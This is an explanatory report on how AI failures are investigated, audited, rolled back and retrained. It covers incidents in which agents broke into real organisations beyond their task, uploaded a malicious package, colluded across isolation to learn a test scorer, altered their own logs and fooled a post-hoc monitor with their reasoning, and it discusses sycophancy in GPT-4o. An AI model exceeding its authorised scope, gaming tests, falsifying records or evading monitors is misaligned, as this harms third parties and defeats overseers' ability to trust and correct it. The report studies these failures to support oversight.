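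The objection to confidentiality is that the $4.5 million it saves the company is money that 90 injured people do not receive. They may never find out why they were hurt, and other users can't decide to avoid the product. A government that keeps such a report secret shares responsibility for these consequences.

The comparison with aviation is also weaker than it first appears. The aviation scheme mainly protects individuals who admit their own mistakes, and passengers can still sue the airline after a crash. An AI safe harbour would protect the company that built the product and profits from it. Engineers who report a problem have a stronger claim to protection than their employer does.

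A law could protect a company's report without protecting the facts behind it. It could bar claimants from using the company's own analysis in court but leave the logs, internal messages and test results available to them, and it could require the company to tell anyone it knows has been injured. A safe harbour could also lapse if the company reports late, leaves out something important or fails to repair the fault by an agreed date. Companies would get less protection than they want, and some would still prefer silence, so the law would also need a fine large enough to make silence the worse choice. The EU's limit of 3% of turnover could be large enough, but California's $1 million is too small to matter much to a company that earns billions.

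## What can an audit or investigation establish after the fact?

When a company reports a failure to an authority, it gives its own account, often in only a few sentences. To check that account, someone has to examine the records, the model or the company itself. People use "audit" and "investigation" loosely for at least four kinds of examination, which can establish different things.

| Examination | What it can establish | What it requires |
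|---|---|---|
| Search of records | Whether a type of failure happened, and how often | Logs that are complete and still exist |
| Rerun of the model | Whether a suspected cause changes the model's behaviour | The saved snapshot and the full input |
| Incident investigation | The order of events, their causes and which safeguards failed | Records, staff to interview and, ideally, reruns |
| Recurring compliance audit | Whether an organisation met a fixed requirement on a given date | A clear requirement and an auditor with access |

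A compliance audit takes place whether or not anything has gone wrong, while the others usually follow a failure or a suspicion of one.

### Running the same model again

Fixed weights make a fault persist, but they also make its cause easier to find, because investigators can rerun the same snapshot many times and change one detail of its input. The earlier test of whether a hidden command made the bookkeeping agent delete invoices worked this way. In a long task, investigators cut the record off just before the harmful action and let the snapshot continue from there many times, with and without the change. The weights are identical in both sets of runs, so a large difference in how often the model takes the harmful action almost certainly comes from the change.

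Small differences are harder to interpret, because a model's outputs are partly random. If the harmful action occurs in a fraction p₁ of n₁ runs with the edit and p₂ of n₂ runs without it, the typical chance error in the difference is:

standard error ≈ √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With 100 runs of each kind and rates of 40% and 50%, the standard error of the difference is 7 percentage points, so the 10-point gap could easily be luck. With 1,000 runs of each kind, the standard error falls to 2.2 points, and luck is a very unlikely explanation.

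Restarting a long task near the end also saves enough computation to make the method practical, but the model then continues from its own earlier misbehaviour, which may lead it to misbehave again. The outside systems it was using have usually changed or gone, so another program has to simulate their replies.

### Searching 141,000 transcripts, then 481 million

Investigators can rerun a failure only after someone has found it. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. In these tests, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found three incidents the next day. In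 each incident, Anthropic's instructions had told the model it was offline, but a configuration mistake gave it internet access and it broke into a real organisation's systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins.

The search had missed a fourth incident. In an alignment assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic explains that it had relied on an AI agent to search the records, and that the agent overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Gathering material for METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, led staff to find the missing set in August, before METR had analysed anything. The fourth incident, which was in that set, dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so detection took about seven months.

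Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, first flagging the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. A Claude model then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

The four incidents involved seven runs, about one for every 69 million transcripts. A random sample of a million transcripts would have had only about a 1.5% chance of including one of those runs, so a targeted search was the only practical option. The search found the four known incidents again, which is reassuring but weak evidence that it was complete. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still catch all four one time in sixteen, and Anthropic's staff knew what these four looked like when they designed the search.

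All this happened in testing, where the company held the full records. A search of customers' conversations would have larger gaps because developers delete many of them within about 30 days.

### How reruns changed Anthropic's explanation

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. It said the models had attacked real companies because they believed the companies were part of the exercise. The evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly called the internet a simulation.

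In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation and conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about their beliefs. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. If a false belief had caused this, evidence against the belief should have made the model stop. Anthropic tested this by editing the record and rerunning the model from points near its harmful actions.

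| Change to the record | Result in the reruns |
|---|---|
| Stronger evidence that the system was real | The model mentioned that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but went ahead in about 45% either way |
| A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | No run continued by the original route; 22% looked for a simulated way to upload the package |
| A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task, placed last | 90% stopped at once |
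| The same reminder, three turns earlier | 40% stopped |
| No reminder | None stopped |

The model's statements changed with the evidence, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was conclusive. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the replies that the model had received from outside systems, each on its own without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the replies to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about 1% of the time in the original run. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which the model explained away inconvenient evidence, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

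The July explanation was partly right, since a flat statement that the host was real did stop the original attack. But it gave the model's stated belief as the cause, and the reruns suggest that this belief was at least partly an excuse for carrying on.

The reruns also showed that two failures that looked alike had different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It knew the company was real, so adding a record of the company's long history barely changed how often it acted against the target, from 69% of reruns to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, mostly reading pages or data, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 had apparently assumed it had permission, so clearer limits on the task might have prevented its attack. Such limits would have been less reliable for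 Mythos 5, which tended to override a reminder within a few turns.

The third model, an unreleased research model, recognised a real company and stopped by itself, which Anthropic cited in July as a reason for cautious optimism. But when staff reran it from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. Anthropic doesn't know how much this matters over a longer run. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100, but it might never stop if its decisions depend heavily on one another.

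### From the model to the people who trained it

Investigators can also replay a saved record through a safeguard to see whether it would have worked. Anthropic tried this with a monitor that reads transcripts after the event. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can halt a run, caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after the incidents with this sort of behaviour in mind, which makes the result less impressive.

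Reruns show what changes a model's behaviour, but not how the model came to behave that way. Anthropic searched its training records and found no single root cause, though it did find a relevant decision. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the version without those exercises, although alignment tests had shown a small decline, because employees found it much more usable and staff suspected that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, staff continued training a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 with a wider set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, that copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

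This is probably the most useful finding in the assessment for accountability, because people made that choice and a regulator or court could ask them about it. No outsider could have discovered it by testing the model.

The figures are uncertain because Anthropic used other models to classify most of the outputs, and staff could check only some of them. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates. The answers also depended on how a question was worded. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of cases when Anthropic described the question as private, and in 13% otherwise. Evidence from tools for reading the model's internal state suggested that it had doubts it never wrote down, but Anthropic regards that evidence as inconclusive. The company was also investigating itself, although it published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check the analysis.

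### Six days at OpenAI

Outside investigators examined the Hugging Face incident on terms that OpenAI set. The agents involved were in internal testing, with about 95% running on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

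Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They read the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The original plan was for two days and about 285 transcripts. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more, which METR says substantially changed the report. To check whether the final set of transcripts was reasonably complete, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the agents in that set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board.

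The investigation found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer for a hacking test worked, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. They expected the scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way, though as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched that check on. The finding corrected the common media account that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers, which they could already produce.

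OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The questions covered the agents' actions, reasoning and cooperation. They left out most of what a regulator would ask about the company: whether similar incidents had happened before, how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, addressed the failure of its monitoring, and Forlini notes that the company admitted some early signals could have led to a faster response. But the outside investigators didn't see that report in advance, and checking it was not part of their job.

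OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version had over a hundred direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

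### Evidence that is too large to read, and partly altered

METR gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol because three people couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised a plainly deceptive act by one of the attacking agents without making clear that it was deceptive. The same model had taken part in the attack, which made it an awkward choice for investigating it. METR found no sign that its analysis agents had lied, but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

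The records were not entirely reliable either. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had made the log show something other than what it had done. Every case the investigators found was small and obviously a trial. They looked for subtler tampering and found none, but a successful forgery would be hard to detect.

The biggest gap was that nobody could rerun the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant investigators could read the agents' stated reasons and not test them. Anthropic was in the same position when it published its mistaken July explanation. A secure copy that investigators could run under supervision would have kept the model contained while allowing those tests.

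METR had asked for more access before it began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data automatically for earlier examples. It expected a full investigation of that kind to take weeks or months.

### Was the investigation independent?

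Critics accepted that the investigators were competent but objected to the terms of the investigation. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, asked why the company had provided data for such a short period and whether it had refused any requests. He pointed out that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently left by OpenAI's agents over several weeks. He also passed on warnings that design changes in OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, could make such investigations harder.

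Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. Companies often cite trade secrets in response to such proposals. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, replies that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

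METR replied that it took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and knew a harsh experience might deter them from inviting investigators again. It says these considerations affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. It still stands by its conclusions and regards OpenAI's willingness to share so much as a good precedent.

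The report contains much that embarrasses OpenAI, so the company evidently did not use its powers to produce a whitewash. The terms were also better than those for METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary (METR, 2026). Readers can have reasonable confidence in the answers to the seven questions. But the critics are still right about the main point, which is that OpenAI chose which questions the investigators could answer and could have declined to invite anyone.

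Anthropic also chose what access to give METR for its own four incidents, and it offered broader terms. These include eight weeks with the option to extend, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and conversations with employees who may share confidential information.

### Investigators who are already inside

An investigator who arrives after a failure loses time negotiating access, and some of the evidence may disappear in the meantime. In autumn 2026 both companies began giving outsiders standing access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

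OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

The comparison with bank examiners is somewhat generous, because bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, while these assessors can only publish or advise. Access before a failure can still reveal weaknesses while there is time to fix them. METR lists two such exercises in 2026, each lasting three weeks. Its staff, joined at OpenAI by a Redwood employee, attacked the systems that the companies use to monitor their own agents. Both exercises uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

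Evaluators who depend on access can also publish unwelcome conclusions. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It found Anthropic's report far from adequate to rule out misalignment. Some of the examples behind that judgment were confidential, so readers can't check them.

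Published work so far concentrates on agents that escape control or deceive their developers. If a public chatbot gives slightly bad medical advice for months, it isn't obvious that any of the embedded assessors would look for it.

### What happened when a city made audits compulsory

Voluntary access depends on a company's goodwill, but a law can require audits. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is one of the few such laws with a record to examine. The law requires any employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote to have had an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

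The central calculation is simple:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 0.5. Auditors calculate these ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a result of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

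For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers presumably used no such tool. The law also covers only tools that play a large part in the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, has decided that its tool isn't covered, or has no tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

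The city's enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of it. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. It had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Most of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department.

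Relying on complaints was a poor choice because individual applicants can rarely see the harm. A law requiring every employer to declare whether it uses such a tool would at least give inspectors a list to check.

Timing is another weakness when the tool runs on a language model. An audit can support a tool's use for a year, but the vendor may replace the model snapshot the week after the audit, and the published ratios would then describe a model the tool no longer uses. If the audit summary named the snapshot, applicants and inspectors could see when it had been replaced.

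## What can be stopped or rolled back without retraining?

A thorough investigation can take weeks, and the faulty model stays in service meanwhile unless somebody restricts it. Developers can contain many faults within hours or days without changing its weights. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues sorted the options into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use a model, restrictions on what it can do, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. They do not list changes to the system prompt, and they treat a return to an earlier model mainly as a fallback for customers. OpenAI used both of these measures in the best-documented case so far.

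The table lists seven steps from mildest to strongest. The speeds are rough estimates, except the rollback speed, which comes from that case.

| Step | How it works | Speed | Cost to users | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block accounts | The service refuses requests from particular people or organisations | Minutes, once staff know whom to block | None, except for people blocked by mistake | The fault, for everyone else |
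| Limit use | The service caps requests per hour, or the number of users | Minutes | Interrupted work, mostly for heavy users | The same failure rate in each conversation |
| Change the system prompt | The operator adds an instruction against the behaviour | Hours, with a quick test | Possible side effects on other answers | The tendency in the weights |
| Tighten output filters | The operator sets the filters to block more outputs | Minutes for a stricter setting, days for a new filter | More refusals of harmless requests | Harmful outputs that the filter doesn't recognise |
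| Switch off a feature | The operator removes a tool, such as web browsing | Minutes to hours | Loss of the feature | Faults that don't depend on it |
| Serve an earlier snapshot | The operator sends requests to older weights | About a day | Loss of the newer version's improvements | Faults that both versions share |
| Withdraw the model | The service stops running it | Minutes in an emergency, months with normal notice | Broken products, lost work, sometimes distress | Copies outside the developer's control |

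### Choosing a step

The right step depends on the cause. When the shop's chatbot told a customer that two cleaning products were safe to mix, the customer had done nothing wrong, so blocking accounts would not help. Limiting use of the chatbot would prevent some accidents, but it would also prevent the same proportion of good answers. Usage limits make more sense against misuse that depends on volume, such as automated disinformation.

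A warning in the shop's system prompt would take almost no effort to add, but it would protect only the shop's customers. A filter on the developer's servers can protect every business that rents the model.

Filters have a different drawback, which is that they also block harmless conversations. Suppose the service with 10 million conversations and 10 harmful outputs a day has a filter that stops six of the 10 and wrongly blocks 1,000 harmless conversations. A stricter setting stops nine but wrongly blocks 20,000, or about 6,300 more harmless conversations for each additional harmful output it stops. That trade-off is worthwhile if the output could kill someone, but not if it is merely rude.

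Removing a tool is often the most reliable step for agents, because it works whether or not the model follows instructions. If the bookkeeping agent has no delete tool, it can't delete the clinic's invoices, even if it tries to follow a hidden command to do so. Employees then have to delete test invoices by hand.

Withdrawing a model is the step companies have most reason to avoid, partly because a company that acts cautiously may lose customers to a competitor whose model has the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days, before many products depended on either. They worry that companies will hesitate more once a hospital or an energy firm relies on the model. They recommend that such customers arrange a fallback in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software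 or human staff, and that contracts explicitly allow the developer to restrict the service.

Some decisions have to be automatic because people can't respond quickly enough. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, the service automatically shuts down for all but essential customers when users mark more than 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. They suggest low thresholds for gentle measures and high ones for drastic measures, since shutting down a service over a false alarm also does harm. They also describe the cord on Toyota's production lines that lets any worker stop the line. An AI company could give night-shift staff similar authority to act without the chief executive's approval.

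### How a rollback works

To roll back a model, the developer needs a saved copy of the earlier snapshot, along with its system prompt and settings. The operator then loads the old weights onto enough servers and points the model's public name to them, so the name users see does not change.

*The AI Rollback Ritual*, a post on the personal engineering blog tianpan.co, recommends returning to the old configuration in stages. The developer first runs it on about 500 saved test cases, then sends it 10% of traffic for 30 minutes, and then sends it the rest if the measurements look normal. The tests matter because the old configuration may have the same fault.

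In the service with 10 million conversations a day, that half-hour trial covers about 21,000 conversations. If users normally complain about 5% of them, the complaint rate measured in the trial would typically be off by about 0.15 percentage points by chance. A rise to 6% would therefore stand out, but a rise to 5.1% would not. Rare failures would probably not appear in the trial at all.

Developers can also release new versions in stages, which limits the damage before anyone notices a problem. If a model gives 10 million answers a day, an update that spoils one in 1,000 would produce 10,000 bad answers a day at full release, but only 100 if it reached 1% of conversations. But fewer people would see the fault, so complaints would build up more slowly.

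It helps to write down the criteria for reversing an update before releasing it. Otherwise staff, including those who built the update, have to argue about the threshold while the fault is affecting users. A developer might choose to reverse an update if the complaint rate rises by half a percentage point, or after a single confirmed case of life-threatening advice. User ratings alone are not enough, since people may like a harmful answer.

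Business customers complicate rollbacks because many of them stay on one snapshot, which engineers call pinning. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* described names that pointed to the newest snapshot of a model and typically moved within a week of a new release. A customer who used such a name would automatically receive both a bad update and its rollback, while a pinned customer would receive neither. All customers using Anthropic's models from the Claude 4.6 generation onward are pinned, because those models have no moving names.

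Pinning protects customers from unexpected changes but can leave an old fault in place for years. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before the company retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews, though OpenAI can move faster if safety requires it. It scheduled its May 2024 GPT-4o snapshot for shutdown in October 2026, 29 months later. Versions that customers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on their own data, keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. A developer that finds a serious fault in an old snapshot can add a filter for pinned customers, but it can't switch them to another version without breaking its promise of stability.

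### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI had to roll back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It published two postmortems. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared while the rollback was finishing, and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May.

The update combined changes involving user feedback, the model's memory of earlier chats, and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a source of scores in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of the main training score, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable answers.

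Before release, the new version did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which the company gave it to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) cites four employees who said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model felt off, and three employees said the team had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers found the behaviour slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing.

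OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh testers' impressions against favourable metrics. It relied on the metrics, and later called that the wrong decision. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, so the problem was already known.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. Users complained almost immediately. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. More seriously, OpenAI found that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

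By Sunday OpenAI had decided to reverse the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly removed much of the harm, though it published no figures. The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users had the old version back and that paying users were still waiting, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025). The first partial fix therefore came about three days after the release began, and the rollback finished roughly two days later.

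OpenAI used the two steps well. The prompt change was imperfect but fast, and it reduced the harm while staff prepared the slower measure. The decision to release the model was weaker. A staged release alone wouldn't have helped much, because the company had already tried the model on a small group and misread the result. The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like sycophantic answers by definition.

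The second postmortem promised several changes to release tests:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits can block a release, even if the evidence is only a proxy measurement or a tester's judgment.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
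- OpenAI improves its automated tests and A/B tests.
- It announces even small updates and lists their known limitations.

OpenAI made the last promise because of a separate mistake. It had expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce the update in advance and said too little about it in the release notes. Users had to work out for themselves that the model had changed.

### What a rollback cannot undo

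A rollback also restores the earlier snapshot's faults. OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back to a version from late March, which employees called GG. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. OpenAI did not go back further because an older version would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The postmortems describe the restored version as more balanced but give no measurement, and without a routine test for sycophancy the company could hardly have known how much of the problem remained.

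O'Brien and colleagues had anticipated this danger. In another of their scenarios, a company discovers that its model has been secretly taking computing power from other users. It shuts the model down and won't restore any earlier version until it has checked that version for the same tendency. That is the right rule for a severe fault. Sycophancy is a matter of degree, so a less flattering version may be acceptable for a few weeks, provided the company measures the remaining sycophancy and sets a date for fixing it by retraining.

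A rollback also doesn't reverse anything the model has already done. If an agent has sent an email or paid a supplier, restoring last month's weights won't recall the email or recover the money. The dental clinic needs a backup of its invoices rather than an older model. Rolling back ChatGPT likewise did not restore the job of anyone who had resigned because it praised a terrible business plan. Neither of OpenAI's postmortems mentions contacting individual users who had received such answers.

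Text from the faulty period can also influence the restored model. If a user continues a conversation in which the chatbot called him a genius, the restored model receives that flattery as input and may continue in the same tone. OpenAI found that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. A developer could reduce this risk by clearing notes the model saved during the affected days or by restarting long conversations, but users would lose things they wanted to keep.

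Some faults lie outside the model's weights, so restoring an older snapshot won't fix them. In 2025, for example, server faults made Claude's answers worse although the weights had not changed. Rolling back in such a case wastes time and may lead staff to think they have fixed the problem.

### When users want the model back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) notes that there was no transition period. Existing conversations with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5. Businesses that used GPT-4o through the API kept access to it.

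The protest was so strong that Altman announced the next day that the model would return for paying users. By 12 August it was back in the standard menu for all paying users, and VentureBeat reported that he had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from those days. About 13% described depending on the model for work, and about 27% expressed emotional attachment. One user, who called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business, said that losing it without notice was a huge blow. Others objected mainly to losing the choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why the protesters were angry but not how many users agreed.

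Users were angry about more than the model's personality. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified roughly 57,000 posts from the same movement and found that users also discussed notice periods, the pace of retirement and whether the replacement was ready. A developer can improve all of these.

But shortly before removing GPT-4o, OpenAI had acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. According to The Decoder, a support group called the Human Line Project has collected roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. Because people brought these cases to a support group, they can't show how common the problem was, but they suggest that some of the people most upset by the withdrawal were also those most at risk from the model. A clinical psychologist quoted in Fortune (2026) thought strongly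 attached users might go through a form of grief.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after bringing it back. OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement on 29 January, saying that newer models now offered much of the warmth people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage probably understates how many people cared, because only paying customers could select the model. Even so, 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million users would be 800,000 people. Small (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people had signed a petition against the retirement.

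ChatGPT users had 15 days' notice, while developers using the corresponding chat version through the API had 91 days, from 18 November to 17 February. It is hard to see why someone who had talked to the model daily for a year needed less notice than a software company.

When a model is withdrawn for safety reasons, longer notice leaves vulnerable people using the faulty model for longer. A developer could close the model to new users at once, add stronger filters and warnings for existing users, and give them a few months to move. If the fault is likely to kill people, the developer should withdraw the model immediately and offer support afterwards. In August 2025 OpenAI did neither, and after a backlash it returned the model to service for half a year.

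### Models that anyone can download

All seven steps assume that the developer controls the servers. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't block a user, change a prompt or replace the snapshot on their machines. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the developer couldn't enforce most of the restrictions. The developer of a closed model has the same problem with stolen copies of its weights.

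The developer can still remove the official download, which stops some new users from getting the faulty version, and publish a corrected version, which helps only those who install it. It can also warn the companies that host the model for others. This warning may achieve the most, because large models need many expensive chips, so most large-scale use runs in commercial data centres. O'Brien and colleagues want developers, governments and these hosts to agree on procedures in advance, including who may order a shutdown and how to trace a harmful system to the customer running it.

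If hosts that carry 90% of a model's use switched to the corrected version, harmful outputs might fall by about 90%. The remaining 10% would come from the users who are hardest to reach, including people running small models on their own computers, companies that have built modified versions, and anyone who prefers the faulty version.

Removing a download can achieve little once people have copied a model's weights. In April 2024 a Microsoft research team released the WizardLM-2 family of language models and took them down almost immediately. The team said it had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then other people had copied the weights, and they soon put them back online. The licence on some of the models allowed redistribution, so those copies were legal. Microsoft wasn't responding to a known injury, and the episode doesn't show that the copies hurt anyone. But the models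 would have been just as hard to recall if someone had discovered a dangerous fault a day after release.

A developer can keep the ability to roll back a new model for longer by offering it only through its own servers at first and publishing the weights some months later. Common faults would probably appear in that time, but rare faults and new ways to misuse the model might be discovered only after the weights were public and could no longer be recalled.

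## How do failures in use change the next model, and do the fixes hold?

A filter or a rollback limits the harm, but the fault remains in the newest weights until the developer trains it out. To do that, staff have to turn the failure into training feedback. The table uses the example of the shop's chatbot, which told a customer that two cleaning products were safe to mix. Suppose the model answers such questions correctly when they list the ingredients but not when they give brand names.

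| Step | In this case | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Collect examples | Staff search stored conversations for similar questions | The logs have expired, or staff look only at conversations that drew complaints |
| Find the common cause | They compare good and bad answers and notice the brand names | They fix only the two products in the complaint |
| Write a test | They write 500 questions with brand names, and a chemist marks the dangerous pairs | The questions repeat one phrasing that real customers rarely use |
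| Create training data or a filter | The chemist writes good answers to similar questions | The examples teach the model to refuse every question about cleaning |
| Retrain | Staff add the examples to the next training run | The run has already started, so the fault survives into another version |
| Check for damage elsewhere | They repeat the company's other tests | Nobody has a test for the ability that got worse |
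| Release in stages | They send 1% of conversations to the new snapshot | The fault is too rare to appear in 1% of conversations |
| Watch live traffic | They grade live answers in the same way as test answers | The grader or the users' questions have changed, so the figures aren't comparable |

### The goblin problem

The best-documented case of a fault going through these steps is a harmless one. In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal habits that might explain it. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins in the model's metaphors asked colleagues to check for those too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch. The increase didn't look alarming, and its cause remained unknown for months.

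Goblins became even more common in ChatGPT's responses with GPT-5.4, and this time staff found that most of the mentions came from the "Nerdy" personality, which users could select. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Staff then compared training outputs for the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the score meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for outputs with creature words.

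OpenAI had applied that score only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI thinks this happened through a feedback loop in which some rewarded outputs mentioned goblins, similar outputs became examples for later training, and the model became more likely to mention them.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the score from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to an instruction in the system prompt. If the habit had been giving dangerous advice, the same timetable would have put a known fault into a new release.

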